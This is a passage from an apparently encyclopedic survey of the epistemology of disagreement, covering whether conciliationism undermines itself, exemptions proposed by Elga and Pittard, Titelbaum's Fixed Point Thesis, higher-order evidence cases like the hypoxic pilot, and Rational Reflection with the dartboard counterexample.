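Pittard sees no reason to favour one level over the other. So a concern for deference gives Connie no reason to change her credence, and she may keep believing conciliationism on the basis of the original arguments. In doing so she refrains from assuming that her own theory is correct, but she need not assume that Steadman's is. She could respond in the same way to a defender of the right-reasons view.

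Blessenohl suggests that Pittard would say Connie has a single concern, to give proper weight to Steadman's views, and that the available responses satisfy it equally well in different ways. On that view, she does not have one reason to move and another to stay, which might have led one to expect her to compromise.

Weintraub thinks they do not satisfy it equally well. Connie's credence in the equal weight view affects how she will respond to disagreements for the rest of her life. If she keeps her full confidence in conciliationism, she reasons as Steadman would like in this one dispute and then goes back to conciliating, which he thinks she should never do. Weintraub also objects that Pittard has to allow more than one rational response to the same evidence, because on his account lowering her credence would be just as deferential as keeping it.

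Blessenohl objects that an exemption is arbitrary, meaning that it lacks a consistent justification. The usual arguments for conciliating about restaurant bills seem to apply equally to disagreement about how to respond to disagreement. A conciliationist who wants an exemption must either show that those arguments do not apply there or find different ones. Elga's appeal to consistency does neither. It may show that conciliationists should stand firm about their theory, but they still need the usual arguments to explain why they should give way about everything else, and those arguments support giving way about the theory too.

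Pittard tries to show that the usual reasons do not apply, but Blessenohl replies that Pittard misdescribes them. Conciliationists normally argue that a peer's dissent is evidence of a mistake, and that people should respond to evidence whether or not doing so is deferential. Blessenohl then offers the best defence of Pittard he can, which is that Steadman's dissent is evidence that conciliationism is false, but if conciliationism is false, dissent is not evidence. So perhaps this evidence defeats itself, and Connie can ignore it.

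He replies with the case of a reader who has been relying on a reference book and finds a sentence in it stating that everything in the book is fictitious. She should trust the book less from then on, not ignore the sentence because it discredits itself. Things might be different if the sentence discredited only itself, but it discredits all the others as well. Likewise, if dissent is evidence, Steadman's dissent is evidence against relying on dissent in general, and Connie should become at least somewhat less confident that she ought to rely on it. This argument seems right, and it counts against any exemption whose defenders treat disagreement as evidence.

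Blessenohl's other objection concerns peers who have doubts about conciliationism without rejecting it. Suppose Connie is certain of Pittard's version of the equal weight view, and a colleague has a credence of .7 in it and .3 in a steadfast view. The colleague does not reject the premise that people should conciliate, so Connie can rely on it without failing to defer to him. She therefore has to average, which gives her a credence of .85 in her theory and .15 in the steadfast view. Now the inconsistency returns. Pittard accepts something like the mixing rule, and the steadfast view recommends that Connie stay at 1. So her credence should be

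(.85 × .85) + (.15 × 1) = .87

but her theory has already required .85. (Blessenohl gives the result as .92, but any difference from .85 is enough for his purpose.) The rule is also strange in itself, since it requires Connie to give ground to someone who mostly agrees with her and none to someone who thinks she is completely wrong.

Pittard's defender could say that deferring on the reasoning level means giving a premise no more weight than the peer gives it. Connie would then do best on that level by giving conciliatory reasoning a weight of .7, which yields

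(.7 × .85) + (.3 × 1) = .895

But this is still a reduction. It does better than staying at 1 on the credence level and no worse on the reasoning level, so it is preferable on grounds of deference. Connie has to lose some confidence in her theory, and even a small loss restarts the inconsistency argument.

Blessenohl leaves open whether any exemption could be justified. But Elga and Pittard have not justified theirs, and able philosophers reject both exemptions, which is why Dixon thinks conciliationists cannot rely on replies of this kind.

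### Making way for another rule

Another way to limit the damage is to let conciliationism apply to itself but weaken what it requires afterwards. Jonathan Matheson proposed such a revision, and in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat* (2015) he defended it against an objection from Clayton Littlejohn. As Gausselin explains the proposal, a requirement about which rule to follow takes priority over the requirements of the rules themselves. So once conciliationism has led someone to favour a rival rule, he should do what the rival recommends, and conciliationism no longer has a separate requirement that could conflict with this.

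This proposal is consistent, like the hospital protocol with its exception. Unlike Elga's exemption, it does not require anyone to be certain of a philosophical theory.

In *A Note Concerning Conciliationism and Self-Defeat* (2014), Littlejohn objects to Matheson's evidentialism, the view that what people are justified in believing depends only on their evidence. According to Gausselin, Littlejohn argues that evidentialism and a linking principle together lead back to incompatible requirements. This might happen if a philosopher's evidence supported both a credence of .52 in internalism and the opinion that .52 is too low, since ranking the rules would not change what his evidence supports.

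Extending the priority rule to higher-order evidence in general has another unwelcome consequence. Suppose distinguished but mistaken philosophers convince Aisha that pilots should never lose confidence because of hypoxia. Her original theory required her to doubt her fuel calculation. But she now rationally prefers a rival theory, and if such preferences take priority, she may stay almost certain of her calculation and head for Hawaii. If her original theory can be overridden this easily, it will not protect people who receive bad philosophical advice.

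### When a peer denies being a peer

Gausselin argues that conciliationists would still face a problem even if they could fully answer the charge of self-undermining. He starts from a case that Thomas Mulligan published in 2015, in which Tom justifiably believes that Jimmy is his intellectual peer. Jimmy disagrees, and says that Tom has good reason to ignore his opinions. If Tom's credence that they are peers is .9 and Jimmy's is .1, the equal weight view requires Tom to move to .5. Tom then no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, although he changed his mind only because he believed that Jimmy was.

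Mulligan hoped that a better definition of "peer" would remove the puzzle. Gausselin doubts it, because the puzzle also arises when nobody mentions Jimmy's abilities. A peer might argue that working out who is as well informed and competent as oneself is too complicated, and that nobody can rationally believe that anyone is her peer. If Tom gives way on this point, he has to suspend judgment about whether the person arguing it is his peer.

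To turn the puzzle into an inconsistency, Gausselin adds a second dispute. Tom and Jimmy spend a summer studying internalism. Tom concludes that it is false, Jimmy concludes that it is true, and Tom suspends judgment because he regards Jimmy as a peer. The next day Jimmy tells him that they are not equals. Gausselin reasons as follows:

1. Jimmy is Tom's peer, so Tom should not believe that internalism is false.
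2. Jimmy, a peer, denies that he is Tom's peer, so Tom should stop believing that he is.
3. If Tom no longer regards Jimmy as a peer, he should go back to believing that internalism is false.
4. So Tom should both believe and not believe that internalism is false.

Elga's exemption does not help here. Tom and Jimmy have no dispute about conciliationism, so Tom can be completely certain of it throughout. Elga also could not extend the exemption to beliefs about who is a peer. Whether a friend judges evidence as well as oneself is an ordinary empirical question, and the answer may change if one of the two has been drinking. If Tom thinks that Zach is his peer and Jim is not, and Zach rates Jim more highly than Tom does, Tom should surely take Zach's opinion of Jim into account.

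Matheson's priority rule does not help either, because it is for choosing between competing rules. Tom has only one rule, and he is unsure whether it applies in his circumstances. Gausselin expects every exemption to fail because each depends on something peculiar to disagreement about conciliationism.

Pittard's argument may be an exception. When Tom lowers his credence that Jimmy is his equal, he relies on the premise that Jimmy's opinion deserves equal weight, and Jimmy rejects that premise. So Tom, like Connie, cannot defer on both levels at once. If Pittard is right about Connie, Tom may keep regarding Jimmy as a peer, which avoids the inconsistency.

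It is also doubtful that step 1 is still true by the second day. Gausselin anticipates this reply from conciliationists and answers that Tom cannot escape the requirement to conciliate merely by deciding that Jimmy is not his peer, because the requirement depends on the evidence about whether Jimmy is a peer. But that evidence includes Jimmy's own statement, which on the equal weight view is enough to lower Tom's credence that Jimmy is a peer to .5. In Littlejohn's formulation, conciliationism applies when someone becomes justified in believing that a peer has reached a competing view, and Tom is no longer justified in believing this.

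Tom can then allow for his uncertainty about whether Jimmy is a peer. Suppose the arguments alone gave him a credence of .9 that internalism is false, and that he should have a credence of .5 if Jimmy is a peer and .9 if he is not. If Tom thinks the two are equally likely, his credence should be (.5 × .5) + (.5 × .9) = .7. Conciliationism requires this single credence because his evidence has changed, and he never has to doubt the theory itself. It is still odd for Tom to trust Jimmy's judgment that Jimmy's judgment is inferior. But as Knoks has pointed out, something similar happens on any theory of disagreement when a trusted witness says something that implies she is unreliable.

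### Doubt without scepticism

Much of this trouble has little to do with disagreement. Justin recommends separating what conciliationism implies about peers from more general claims about higher-order evidence. Justin thinks conciliationism probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect people's opinions about the original question at all, but whether it should is unsettled. In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield argues that people who think higher-order evidence should affect those opinions have a problem even when nobody questions their theory. They want to retreat from their beliefs in ordinary cases of self-doubt without retreating from everything, and she thinks they cannot explain why they should stop where they do.

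She begins with a harmless case. Someone walking to work hears about a house fire and starts to wonder whether she left the stove on. She sets aside her belief that it is off and asks whether she can infer it again from her other beliefs. She remembers cleaning the stove just before she left, and she would have noticed if it had been on. So she recovers the belief and walks on.

In a case adapted from Sophie Horowitz, a detective has two suspects in a jewel theft. Before looking at the evidence, she has a credence of .5 in the guilt of each. After working through the night, she correctly concludes that the evidence points to one of them, Lucy. Her partner then reminds her that when she reasons late at night, she is always very confident but does no better than chance. If she sets aside the night's reasoning, she has no way to recover her belief about Lucy. Many philosophers think that her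 credence in Lucy's guilt should go back to .5.

The detective could resist self-doubt by rechecking the fingerprints, the letter and the distances, concluding again that Lucy did it, and inferring that this must be one of the nights when her conclusion is right. Philosophers appeal to independence principles to rule this out. These principles require people to assess their own reliability without using the reasoning that is in doubt.

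But if we set aside all reasoning from past to future, we cannot recover our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow either, and few people give up the belief for that reason. Why, then, should the detective lower her confidence to .5 when the rest of us may go on expecting the sunrise? Steadfast philosophers do not have to answer, because they would let the detective keep her belief. Neither do sceptics, who would give up both beliefs, or people who think, as Rinard does, that they can argue their way out of scepticism.

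Christensen and Katia Vavova propose in answer that people should become less confident when they have independent reason to think they are mistaken, but not merely because they lack independent reason to think they are right. When the detective sets aside her reasoning about the case, her record on such nights still gives her good reason to think she made a mistake. When we set aside all reasoning from past to future, we have no reason to think we are right about the sunrise, but also none to think we are wrong.

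This matches most people's verdicts, but Schoenfield argues that it will look unmotivated to anyone who wants accurate beliefs and is deciding whether to retreat. If the detective uses her reasoning about the evidence to decide, she will conclude that Lucy is guilty and that retreating would make her less accurate. The news about her record does not change this, because her tiredness has nothing to do with who took the jewels. If she decides without that reasoning, she has already retreated. The same is true of the sunrise, so the difference that Christensen and Vavova point to affects neither decision.

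Schoenfield argues that no standpoint is neutral about whether people may use their own reasoning, because any set of commitments either permits them to use it or does not. She also thinks she can explain why the proposal seems so attractive. If people have good reason, all things considered, to think they are mistaken, they should think so. But a reason that looks good only after they have set aside some of what they know may not be good all things considered. Similarly, nobody thinks we should change our minds whenever a less informed neighbour has good reason to think us wrong.

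Schoenfield once suggested a different answer. If the detective sets aside her reasoning, she is left with a precise credence of .5, and someone with that credence will expect any other credence to be less accurate. But someone who sets aside all reasoning from past to future may have no idea how likely a sunrise is. We might represent her state by the whole range of credences from 0 to 1, and she would then have no objection to becoming more confident. Schoenfield now doubts that this works in general, because a sceptic may hold that people with no evidence either way should divide their confidence equally. The sceptic's credence in a sunrise would then be .5 too.

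She concludes that deliberation aimed at the truth cannot settle whether to retreat. People who receive higher-order evidence may abandon a belief or keep it, and they may be sceptics or not. She allows that Christensen and Vavova's principle may be a truth about rationality, but she doubts the value of a principle that gives a truth-seeker no reason to follow it.

Her own robot example suggests that a truth-seeker may have such a reason if she thinks about it early enough. An engineer sending a robot to Mars expects it to do no better than chance at certain calculations when its battery is low, so she will program it to discard those results when it detects a low battery. But she knows that its beliefs about Earth are true, so she will not program it to discard them whenever it wonders how it got them.

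The detective could make a similar plan before her night shift. Suppose she expects to end up with a credence of .95 in one suspect's guilt and to be right half the time. If we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the suspect is guilty and 0 if not), a credence of .95 has an average inaccuracy of about .45, and a credence of .5 has one of .25. So she has good reason to plan to lower her credence to .5, but no comparable reason to plan to change her beliefs about the sunrise.

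Schoenfield warns against taking much comfort from the robot. People who reason this way already rely on what they have learned from experience, so they will not persuade a sceptic. And once the detective has the evidence in front of her, her plan will seem to lead her away from the truth in this case. The first point should not trouble someone who only wants to know which of her ordinary beliefs to doubt. The second is more serious, because the detective needs the plan precisely when her own reasoning gives her grounds to abandon it.

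A conciliationist deciding whether to exempt her theory faces the same choice. If she sets aside the reasoning that persuaded her of it, she has no basis for the certainty that Elga recommends. If she uses that reasoning, she will conclude that her critics are wrong and that she can safely ignore them. But it is hard to see how she could defend relying on her own disputed reasoning about disagreement while holding that the diner should set aside her arithmetic when a friend gets a different answer.

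## Whether a rational person can be wrong about rationality

Elga's exemption protects one theory from one kind of evidence, other people's disagreement with it. Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis, from *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), offers much wider protection. It is the best-known basis for denying premise 2 of the inconsistency argument, which is that evidence can make it rational to doubt a theory of rational belief even if the theory is true.

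Titelbaum sums up his view in the slogan "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." On most subjects a person can be rational and wrong. For example, an auditor can rationally conclude from forged accounts that an honest treasurer is a thief. If Titelbaum is right, nobody can be rational and wrong in this way about what rationality requires. Someone whose brilliant teachers persuaded her of a false theory of rational belief would then be irrational to believe it, however good their arguments seemed.

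The thesis is that no situation permits a false belief about which states are permissible in which situations, as long as the truth is a priori, meaning that people can know it without empirical evidence. A person's situation is whatever helps to settle which attitudes are rational for her, such as her evidence, and her overall state is all her beliefs and intentions at one time. A situation permits a state if the state has no rational flaw there, and it requires an attitude if every state it permits includes that attitude. Someone who misreads what Frank wrote on a napkin may still rationally but falsely believe that he wrote down a requirement of rationality, because her mistake is about what he wrote.

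The thesis doesn't require anyone to have opinions about rationality. A child who has never considered the subject has no false beliefs about it.

### From a forbidden combination to a forbidden belief

Titelbaum argues from a linking principle that he calls the Akratic Principle. No situation permits a state that includes both an attitude and the belief that rationality forbids that attitude in one's current situation. The principle criticises the combination without saying which half to give up. His first argument then goes as follows:

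1. Suppose a situation requires attitude A but also permits a state that includes the belief that rationality forbids A there.
2. Since the situation requires A, every state it permits includes A.
3. So the state in question includes both A and the belief that rationality forbids A.
4. By the Akratic Principle, no situation permits that state.
5. So no situation that requires A permits the belief that rationality forbids A there.

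The argument is valid, although it may seem to confuse a ban on a combination with a ban on one half of it. The situation already requires A, so a ban on combining A with the belief rules out the belief. Similarly, if a doctor must never give two drugs together and her patient has to have one of them, she must not give the other.

The same supposition limits what the argument can prove. The argument does not cover attitudes that rationality permits but does not require. Suppose the evidence permits a juror either to believe that the defendant is guilty or to suspend judgment. If she suspends judgment because she thinks rationality forbids belief, she is wrong about rationality but not akratic. More importantly, conciliationists can accept the argument's conclusion. They think that once the diner hears her friend's answer, her situation no longer requires her to believe that each share is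 $43, so on their view she makes no mistake about her situation if she agrees with them.

Titelbaum therefore needs to extend the result to mistakes about other situations, including situations the person was in earlier. He starts with the simple rule that people should believe what they are told. Suppose someone tells a woman that it is irrational to believe what one is told. If she obeys the rule, she believes this because someone told her, while thinking it irrational to believe things for that reason. So the rule needs an exception, and the obvious one is "unless it contradicts this rule", which resembles Elga's exemption.

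Rules with exceptions of this kind can still undermine one another. Suppose there are also rules that people should believe what they see and whatever follows from their beliefs, each with an exception for claims that contradict that rule. The woman sees that she has hands, and someone tells her, "Either it is irrational to believe what one is told, or you have no hands." This doesn't contradict the rule about testimony, so she should believe it. She should also believe that she has hands. These beliefs imply that it is irrational to believe what one is told, so she should believe that too, which makes her akratic again.

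Titelbaum's remedy is a much larger exception, under which no rule ever permits a belief that contradicts an a priori truth about what rationality requires. A narrower exception, covering only what rationality requires in the person's current situation, would be enough to prevent akrasia, but he calls it "egregiously ad hoc". He thinks the most obvious reason why evidence cannot mislead people about the requirements of their own situation is that they all have a priori justification for the truth about them, which no empirical evidence can outweigh. Since people can reflect on other situations in the same way, they should have the same justification for the truth about what rationality requires there.

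In *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat*, Skipper defends the smaller exception. In his example, Mary rationally believes that her son Peter is a brilliant pianist. Then she reads a study showing that most parents overrate their children, and concludes that her evidence never justified her belief. Mary was in fact unbiased, so she is now wrong about what rationality permitted before she read the study. But reading it puts her in a new situation, in which she should give up her belief about Peter, and she is not akratic if she does.

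On this account, a rational person could be wrong about any truth about rationality. People can be rationally wrong about what is rational in any situation except their own, because evidence strong enough to mislead them about their own situation also moves them to a new one. Similarly, a camera can photograph every spot on a beach except the one it is on, but it could photograph that spot from somewhere else.

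Skipper's reply works for Mary and the diner, but it is less useful to a conciliationist who has begun to doubt conciliationism, because a theory of disagreement also applies to her current situation. Suppose conciliationism is true and requires her to have a credence of .52 in internalism, but critics persuade her that the steadfast view is true and that she should have a credence of .9. She is then wrong about what is rational in her current situation, and further evidence cannot help by moving her to a new one, because conciliationism applies there too. So even the smaller exception implies that her critics could not rationally have convinced her.

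### A thousand mathematicians

Titelbaum applies the thesis to disagreement by imagining Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and work separately on the same problem. Greg gets it right and Ben gets it wrong. The right-reasons view holds that Greg should not change his opinion when he learns of Ben's answer. The usual objection is that Greg should surely give way if enough experts disagree with him, so he should give way at least a little to Ben.

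Titelbaum turns this objection into an argument for the right-reasons view. If a hundred mathematicians should make Greg suspend judgment, then a thousand should presumably make him accept their answer. They would also tell him that the figures never supported his own answer, and it would be odd to trust them about the sum but not about what the figures supported. Greg would then have a false belief about what his original evidence required, which the Fixed Point Thesis forbids. Titelbaum concludes that a thousand experts should not make Greg accept their answer, and infers that a hundred should not make him suspend judgment and that Ben should not make him change his view at all.

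Many people will want to know how Greg can tell that he, rather than Ben, is right. Titelbaum answers that the right-reasons view is a conditional rule about what people should do if they judged their evidence correctly, and that other rules determine whether they did. Ben may also try to follow the view by sticking to his wrong answer, but he should have had Greg's answer from the start.

The inference from a thousand experts to a hundred is the weakest part of the argument. Greg can suspend judgment about both the answer and what the figures support without believing anything false about rationality. Perhaps expert dissent can lead him to suspend judgment but not to adopt the opposite answer. It is hard to see why its influence should stop there, but Titelbaum allows something similar. He would accept that the experts reduce Greg's justification for his answer, as long as they never make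 the opposite answer better justified. If Greg's confidence should reflect how much justification he has, he should then lose some confidence, which is all that mild conciliationists ask.

### Doubt without false belief

Premise 2 is also about doubt rather than disbelief. A philosopher whose credence in conciliationism falls from .9 to .5 does not believe anything false about rationality. Titelbaum works only with belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, and his thesis forbids only false beliefs. Rejecting premise 2 would require the stronger claim that no evidence can make it rational even to be unsure of a truth about rationality.

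In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper argues that people should always be certain what they should believe. He thinks that uncertainty about this leads to at least a mild form of akrasia. Suppose the diner has a credence of .9 that the answer is $43 and thinks the rational credence is either .9 or .5. She suspects that her credence is too high and has no worry that it is too low, so by her own judgment she should probably be less confident.

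Skipper argues that certainty of this kind need not make people insensitive to evidence of their mistakes. For instance, the diner might be certain that .5 became the rational credence when her friend disagreed. But this requires her to be certain of conciliationism, or at least of what it implies about her case, and able philosophers dispute both.

Titelbaum tries to make fixed points less surprising by comparing them with logical omniscience, the familiar requirement that people be certain of every logical truth. One argument for it starts from the principle that if one claim entails another, people should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. For example, nobody should be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Every claim entails every logical truth, so people should not be more confident of any claim than of a logical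 truth.

Suppose we drop this requirement and allow someone a credence of only .8 in the claim that if all humans are mortal, the human Socrates is mortal. She may then have a credence of .9 that all humans are mortal and only .7 that Socrates is, and we can no longer criticise her for failing to draw the obvious conclusion. Titelbaum thinks that requirements of rationality in general depend in this way on a requirement not to doubt certain propositions, and that one of these propositions is the statement of the requirement itself.

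But the comparison does not support the thesis without the Akratic Principle. In the Socrates example, doubt about the conditional permits the odd credences because of how probabilities add up. No similar calculation shows that people who doubt a requirement of rationality may ignore it. A philosopher who doubts that she should conciliate may still have to conciliate, unless some linking principle exempts her.

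### Demands on limited thinkers

The standard objection to logical omniscience is that it demands too much, because there are infinitely many logical truths and some are too obscure for anyone to recognise. Titelbaum replies that we can limit the requirement to claims the person has some attitude towards and, if necessary, to truths that are sufficiently obvious or accessible to her. He says the Fixed Point Thesis can be limited in the same way.

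If the thesis covers only what is reasonably accessible, it has little bearing on conciliationism. Greg's sum is easy enough that a mistake about it is a failure of rationality, but the correct theory of disagreement is hard enough that able philosophers have argued about it for decades. The limited thesis may therefore not forbid mistakes about that theory. Without the limit, the thesis implies that everyone who holds a false theory of disagreement is irrational, however carefully she reached it.

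Titelbaum could reply that evidence requires a belief only if the person can see how it supports that belief, so anyone subject to a requirement already has what she needs to recognise it. This seems right about Greg's sum. But a person could see that some figures support an answer without being able to work out a general theory of what people should do when others add the figures differently.

Joshua Schechter's "Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure" (2013) gives a reason to think that fallible people should sometimes doubt even flawless reasoning. Suppose someone starts from a justified belief and makes a chain of a hundred valid deductions. If she usually gets 99 out of 100 such steps right, her chance of completing the chain without a mistake is only about 37%. Schechter argues that she can be justified in believing the premise but not the conclusion, even if she made no mistakes.

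Titelbaum cites Schechter's paper as one of several that revise familiar principles to suit people who are unsure what rationality requires. He argues that if such uncertainty is itself a rational mistake, the revisions may be unnecessary. A person who persists in the mistake has no flawless option and must weigh one flaw against another, so the fact that she can't satisfy a principle without violating another is no objection to it. This view is consistent, but it seems to count a mathematician's doubts about an unchecked proof with simple steps as a rational flaw just because the proof turns out to be sound.

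### Why rationality would be an exception

Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, asks why rationality should be the one subject on which evidence cannot rationally mislead people. She presents the problem as a conflict between three plausible claims:

1. The requirements of rationality apply to everyone in every situation.
2. One of them is a ban on akrasia.
3. People can make rational mistakes about any subject, including what rationality requires.

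Someone who rationally held a false opinion about rationality would face incompatible demands, as in Littlejohn's objection to Elga. We can accept that such conflicts sometimes happen, or reject one of the three claims. Field argues against rejecting the third.

She first argues against Titelbaum's suggestion that everyone has a priori justification for the truth about rationality that no evidence can outweigh. If this is a factual claim about what justification people have, we would need to look at actual people to establish it. If it is part of the concept of rationality, it needs an explanation, particularly since most recent defenders of a priori justification think experience can defeat such justification. The obviousness of basic logic might explain why nobody can rationally doubt it, but rational requirements that vary with a person's situation are much less obvious.

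The second argument Field criticizes is from Littlejohn (2015), who holds that being rational means handling reasons competently, and that false beliefs about what reasons demand reveal incompetence. Field replies with two imaginary people whose beliefs about everything except rationality are perfectly rational. The first suspends judgment about what rationality requires. The second accepts a false theory of rationality but does not follow it. If competence requires true beliefs about rationality, the first person is incompetent, and so is almost everyone except a few epistemologists. If it requires only having no false beliefs about rationality, the second person is incompetent and the first is not, even though both handle their other reasons equally well. Field adds that skilled people often have false beliefs about what their skill requires. A good cyclist, for example, may be wrong about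 how she stays upright.

One could answer that the second person is akratic and the first is not, but then the whole argument depends on the Akratic Principle. Field does not refute Titelbaum's derivation, because he offers a priori justification only as the most obvious explanation of his result. But she shows that the result has little support apart from the principle. She points out that people who find the Fixed Point Thesis incredible can reject the principle instead of accepting the thesis. Philosophers who think akrasia is sometimes rational already reject it.

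Titelbaum regards the Akratic Principle as too central to give up. He thinks the meaning of "rational" makes it irrational to keep an attitude that one believes to be irrational, just as the meaning of "bachelor" makes it irrational to believe that a confirmed bachelor is married. Like Weatherson, he warns conciliationists that they need such a principle to explain why Greg should change his answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Titelbaum's earlier paper and his "Return to Reason" (2019) as defences of the view that people's beliefs should line up with their beliefs about rationality.

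### The cost in the cockpit

Titelbaum says his treatment of Greg applies equally to hypoxia, so Aisha, who calculated correctly, should stay confident that her fuel will last. If a hundred pilots at her altitude all conclude that they have enough fuel and only fifty are right, then on the right-reasons view those fifty should stay confident, and the other fifty should never have been confident. But all hundred feel clear-headed and can tell themselves that they are among the fifty who are right, and if they all fly on, half will run out of fuel.

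Titelbaum admits that it feels "preposterous" for Greg to hold out against a thousand experts, and he explains the feeling as an overextension of our normal trust in testimony. That explanation does not fit Aisha's case well, because she has only an altimeter and some statistics about pilots, and nobody has told her what her gauges support.

He also allows that Greg's case may be a dilemma in which every available state has some rational flaw, and he stresses that he is evaluating states of mind, not giving advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Declan Smithies takes a related approach in a 2019 book. Smithies holds that ideal rationality requires omniscience about rational requirements, and he adds a separate account of rationality for people who fall short. Either approach might allow Aisha to turn back. But we would then need a theory of what imperfect people should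 do, and they could receive misleading evidence about that theory too. Titelbaum notes that if the new theory also forbids akrasia, his argument applies to it too.

### Whether the pilot is doubting rationality

Philosophers still disagree about whether evidence of hypoxia should change the pilot's mind about her fuel. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, argues that the usual argument for changing it is flawed. In Schoenfield's version, the pilot's credence that she can reach Los Angeles is .5 before she looks at her gauges and high afterwards, until she learns of the hypoxia. Most philosophers who think she should then return to .5 say this is because she should become unsure whether the readings support her conclusion.

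This explanation conflicts with the standard Bayesian account of learning, on which people should adopt the credences they previously had conditional on what they have now learned. Before take-off, the pilot does not think the state of her brain during the flight will affect what the gauge readings show about the fuel. If the readings support her conclusion, she should already be confident of it conditional on both the readings and the hypoxia. So learning of the hypoxia should not change her confidence in the conclusion.

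Bayesians have no such trouble with faulty eyesight. Suppose someone has a credence of .8 that a wall is red, sees that it looks red, and then learns that her colour vision does no better than chance. She should return to .8, because the wall's looking red to her is no evidence that it is red. Schoenfield asks whether the pilot can treat her reasoning as an instrument too. The pilot would start with a credence of .5 that the readings support her conclusion, become more confident when her reasoning indicates that they do, and return to .5 when she learns that her reasoning was faulty.

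But if .5 is the rational starting point, the readings support a high credence that the pilot will reach Los Angeles only when combined with the output of her reasoning. A pilot who understood this would be almost certain that the readings alone support neither conclusion, so she could hardly judge that they support one of them. Schoenfield concludes that we cannot treat reasoning as an instrument for detecting what rationality requires while also making rationality depend on how people use that instrument.

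She then sketches another model, in which the pilot has both instantaneous credences, the opinions she would give at once if asked, and reflective credences, those she would reach after careful thought. Before the pilot reasons, her instantaneous credences leave her uncertain what she would conclude. She normally defers to her reflective opinion as she would to an expert's, but stops when she learns that she is hypoxic. So she loses confidence about the fuel without having to doubt any truth about rationality.

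If this model works, we can reject premise 2 without telling Aisha to fly on. The model is less helpful for a philosopher who doubts conciliationism. Aisha wants to know about fuel, so we can describe her doubts without mentioning rationality. But conciliationism is a theory of rationality, so anyone who doubts it doubts a claim about what rationality requires.

Other recent proposals try to avoid a simple choice between revising a belief and keeping it. Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, relies on a distinction between attitudes people form as conclusions of their reasoning and attitudes they have only while reasoning. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that what "ought" refers to depends on the context, so the correct answer does too.

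### The true theory and one's own

Even if evidence can never make it rational to doubt the true theory, philosophers may have good reason to doubt the theories they have written down. Suppose a philosopher has published four versions of a theory of disagreement, and critics have found a counterexample to each. Her record suggests that her fifth version is probably wrong too. According to the Fixed Point Thesis, she would be making a rational mistake if she believed this version was false when it was true. But the thesis does not rule out doubting a false theory, and she cannot use it to find out whether hers is true.

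The universal a priori justification that Titelbaum suggests would not settle the matter either. It is propositional justification, which a person can have for a claim without believing it or noticing what supports it. The philosopher might have this justification for the true theory while confidently defending a false one. Conciliationists and their critics could all accept the Fixed Point Thesis, and so agree that no one can rationally doubt the true theory of disagreement, without knowing which theory that is.

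## Principles that tie belief to opinions about what is rational

Titelbaum's thesis and the inconsistency argument both rely on a linking principle, which makes what a person may rationally believe depend on her opinion about what is rational to believe. In the inconsistency argument, this principle is premise 3, that anyone who rationally doubts a theory must change the beliefs it governs to reflect that doubt. Premise 3 does not specify how large the change should be, and the most natural way to make it precise has counterexamples.

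### Believing against one's own judgment

"Akrasia" is a Greek word for lack of self-control, and philosophers use it for acting against one's own judgment about what to do. Epistemic akrasia, the corresponding fault in belief, is holding a belief or credence that one believes is irrational.

In *Epistemic Akrasia*, Christensen describes a medical resident, Anya, who learns that she is too tired to trust her own work. If she concludes that her high confidence in a dose is probably irrational but stays just as confident, she is being irrational, even if the dose is correct.

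The weakest linking principle covers only people who have no doubts about which credences they ought to have. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, holds that if a rational person is certain exactly which credences she ought to have, she has them. He imagines Joe, who violates this principle because he is certain that he ought to be 99 per cent confident of rain but is only 1 per cent confident of it.

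Titelbaum's Akratic Principle is stronger, and applies to Anya even though she is not certain that her confidence is irrational. But it does not apply to Apollo. He has a credence of .5 about the injured player and thinks there is an even chance that this is the rational credence, so he doubts it without believing that it is irrational.

### Deferring to the rational credence

In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) looks for a principle that covers doubts like Apollo's. He compares two people who are .7 confident that the next American president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that .7 is exactly the credence her evidence supports, but she has no particular reason to think it too high or too low. Brayden, a staunch Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the likelihood of outcomes he dreads and never underestimates it. Ava can reasonably keep her credence, but Brayden should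 lower his.

The principle that Christensen considers is

cr(P | the rational credence in P is x) = x

where the bar means "on the supposition that". For example, on the supposition that the rational credence in rain is .9, a person's credence in rain should be .9. It follows that her actual credence should be an average of all the credences she thinks might be rational, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is to be the rational one. We can call this average her expected rational credence. The mixing rule that Connie followed applies the same idea to two theories.

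Rational Reflection also gives the right answer when someone gets expert advice about her evidence. Suppose a bettor has a credence of .4 that a horse will finish in the money, and an oracle she has every reason to trust tells her that the rational credence on her evidence is .7. She should move to about .7. If the oracle tells her only that the rational credence is between .6 and .8, she should move into that range.

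### The dartboard

The best-known kind of counterexample comes from Timothy Williamson, and Sophie Horowitz adapted it to a dartboard. The blank board has an invisible grid, and darts can land only where two grid lines cross. The grid is so fine that the thrower cannot tell by looking exactly where her dart is. In the numerical version Christensen uses, she can narrow its position to the point where it landed and the four points next to it. She should think these five equally likely, and she knows all of this.

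Suppose the dart lands at point p. The thrower should have a credence of .2 in each of five points, p and the four around it. She should therefore be .8 confident that the dart is on the ring formed by those four points. The dart is not on the ring, but she cannot see that.

Now consider what she should think about her own credence. If the dart is at p, .8 is the rational credence in the claim that it is on the ring. But if the dart is at the point just above p, she should divide her confidence between that point and its own four neighbours. Only one of those five points is on the ring around p, so the rational credence in the claim would be .2. The same goes for the other three points on the ring. Since she has a credence of .2 that the dart is at p and .8 that it is on the ring, her expected rational credence is

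(.2 × .8) + (.8 × .2) = .32

She is therefore .8 confident that her credence is much too high and certain that it is not too low, even though .8 is the rational credence for her to have.

Rational Reflection gives the wrong result for both of the credences she thinks might be rational. Her credence that the dart is on the ring should be 0 on the supposition that .8 is rational, because the dart must then be at p, and 1 on the supposition that .2 is rational, because it must then be on the ring. If a credence of .8 is enough for belief, the ban on believing what one believes to be irrational also fails.

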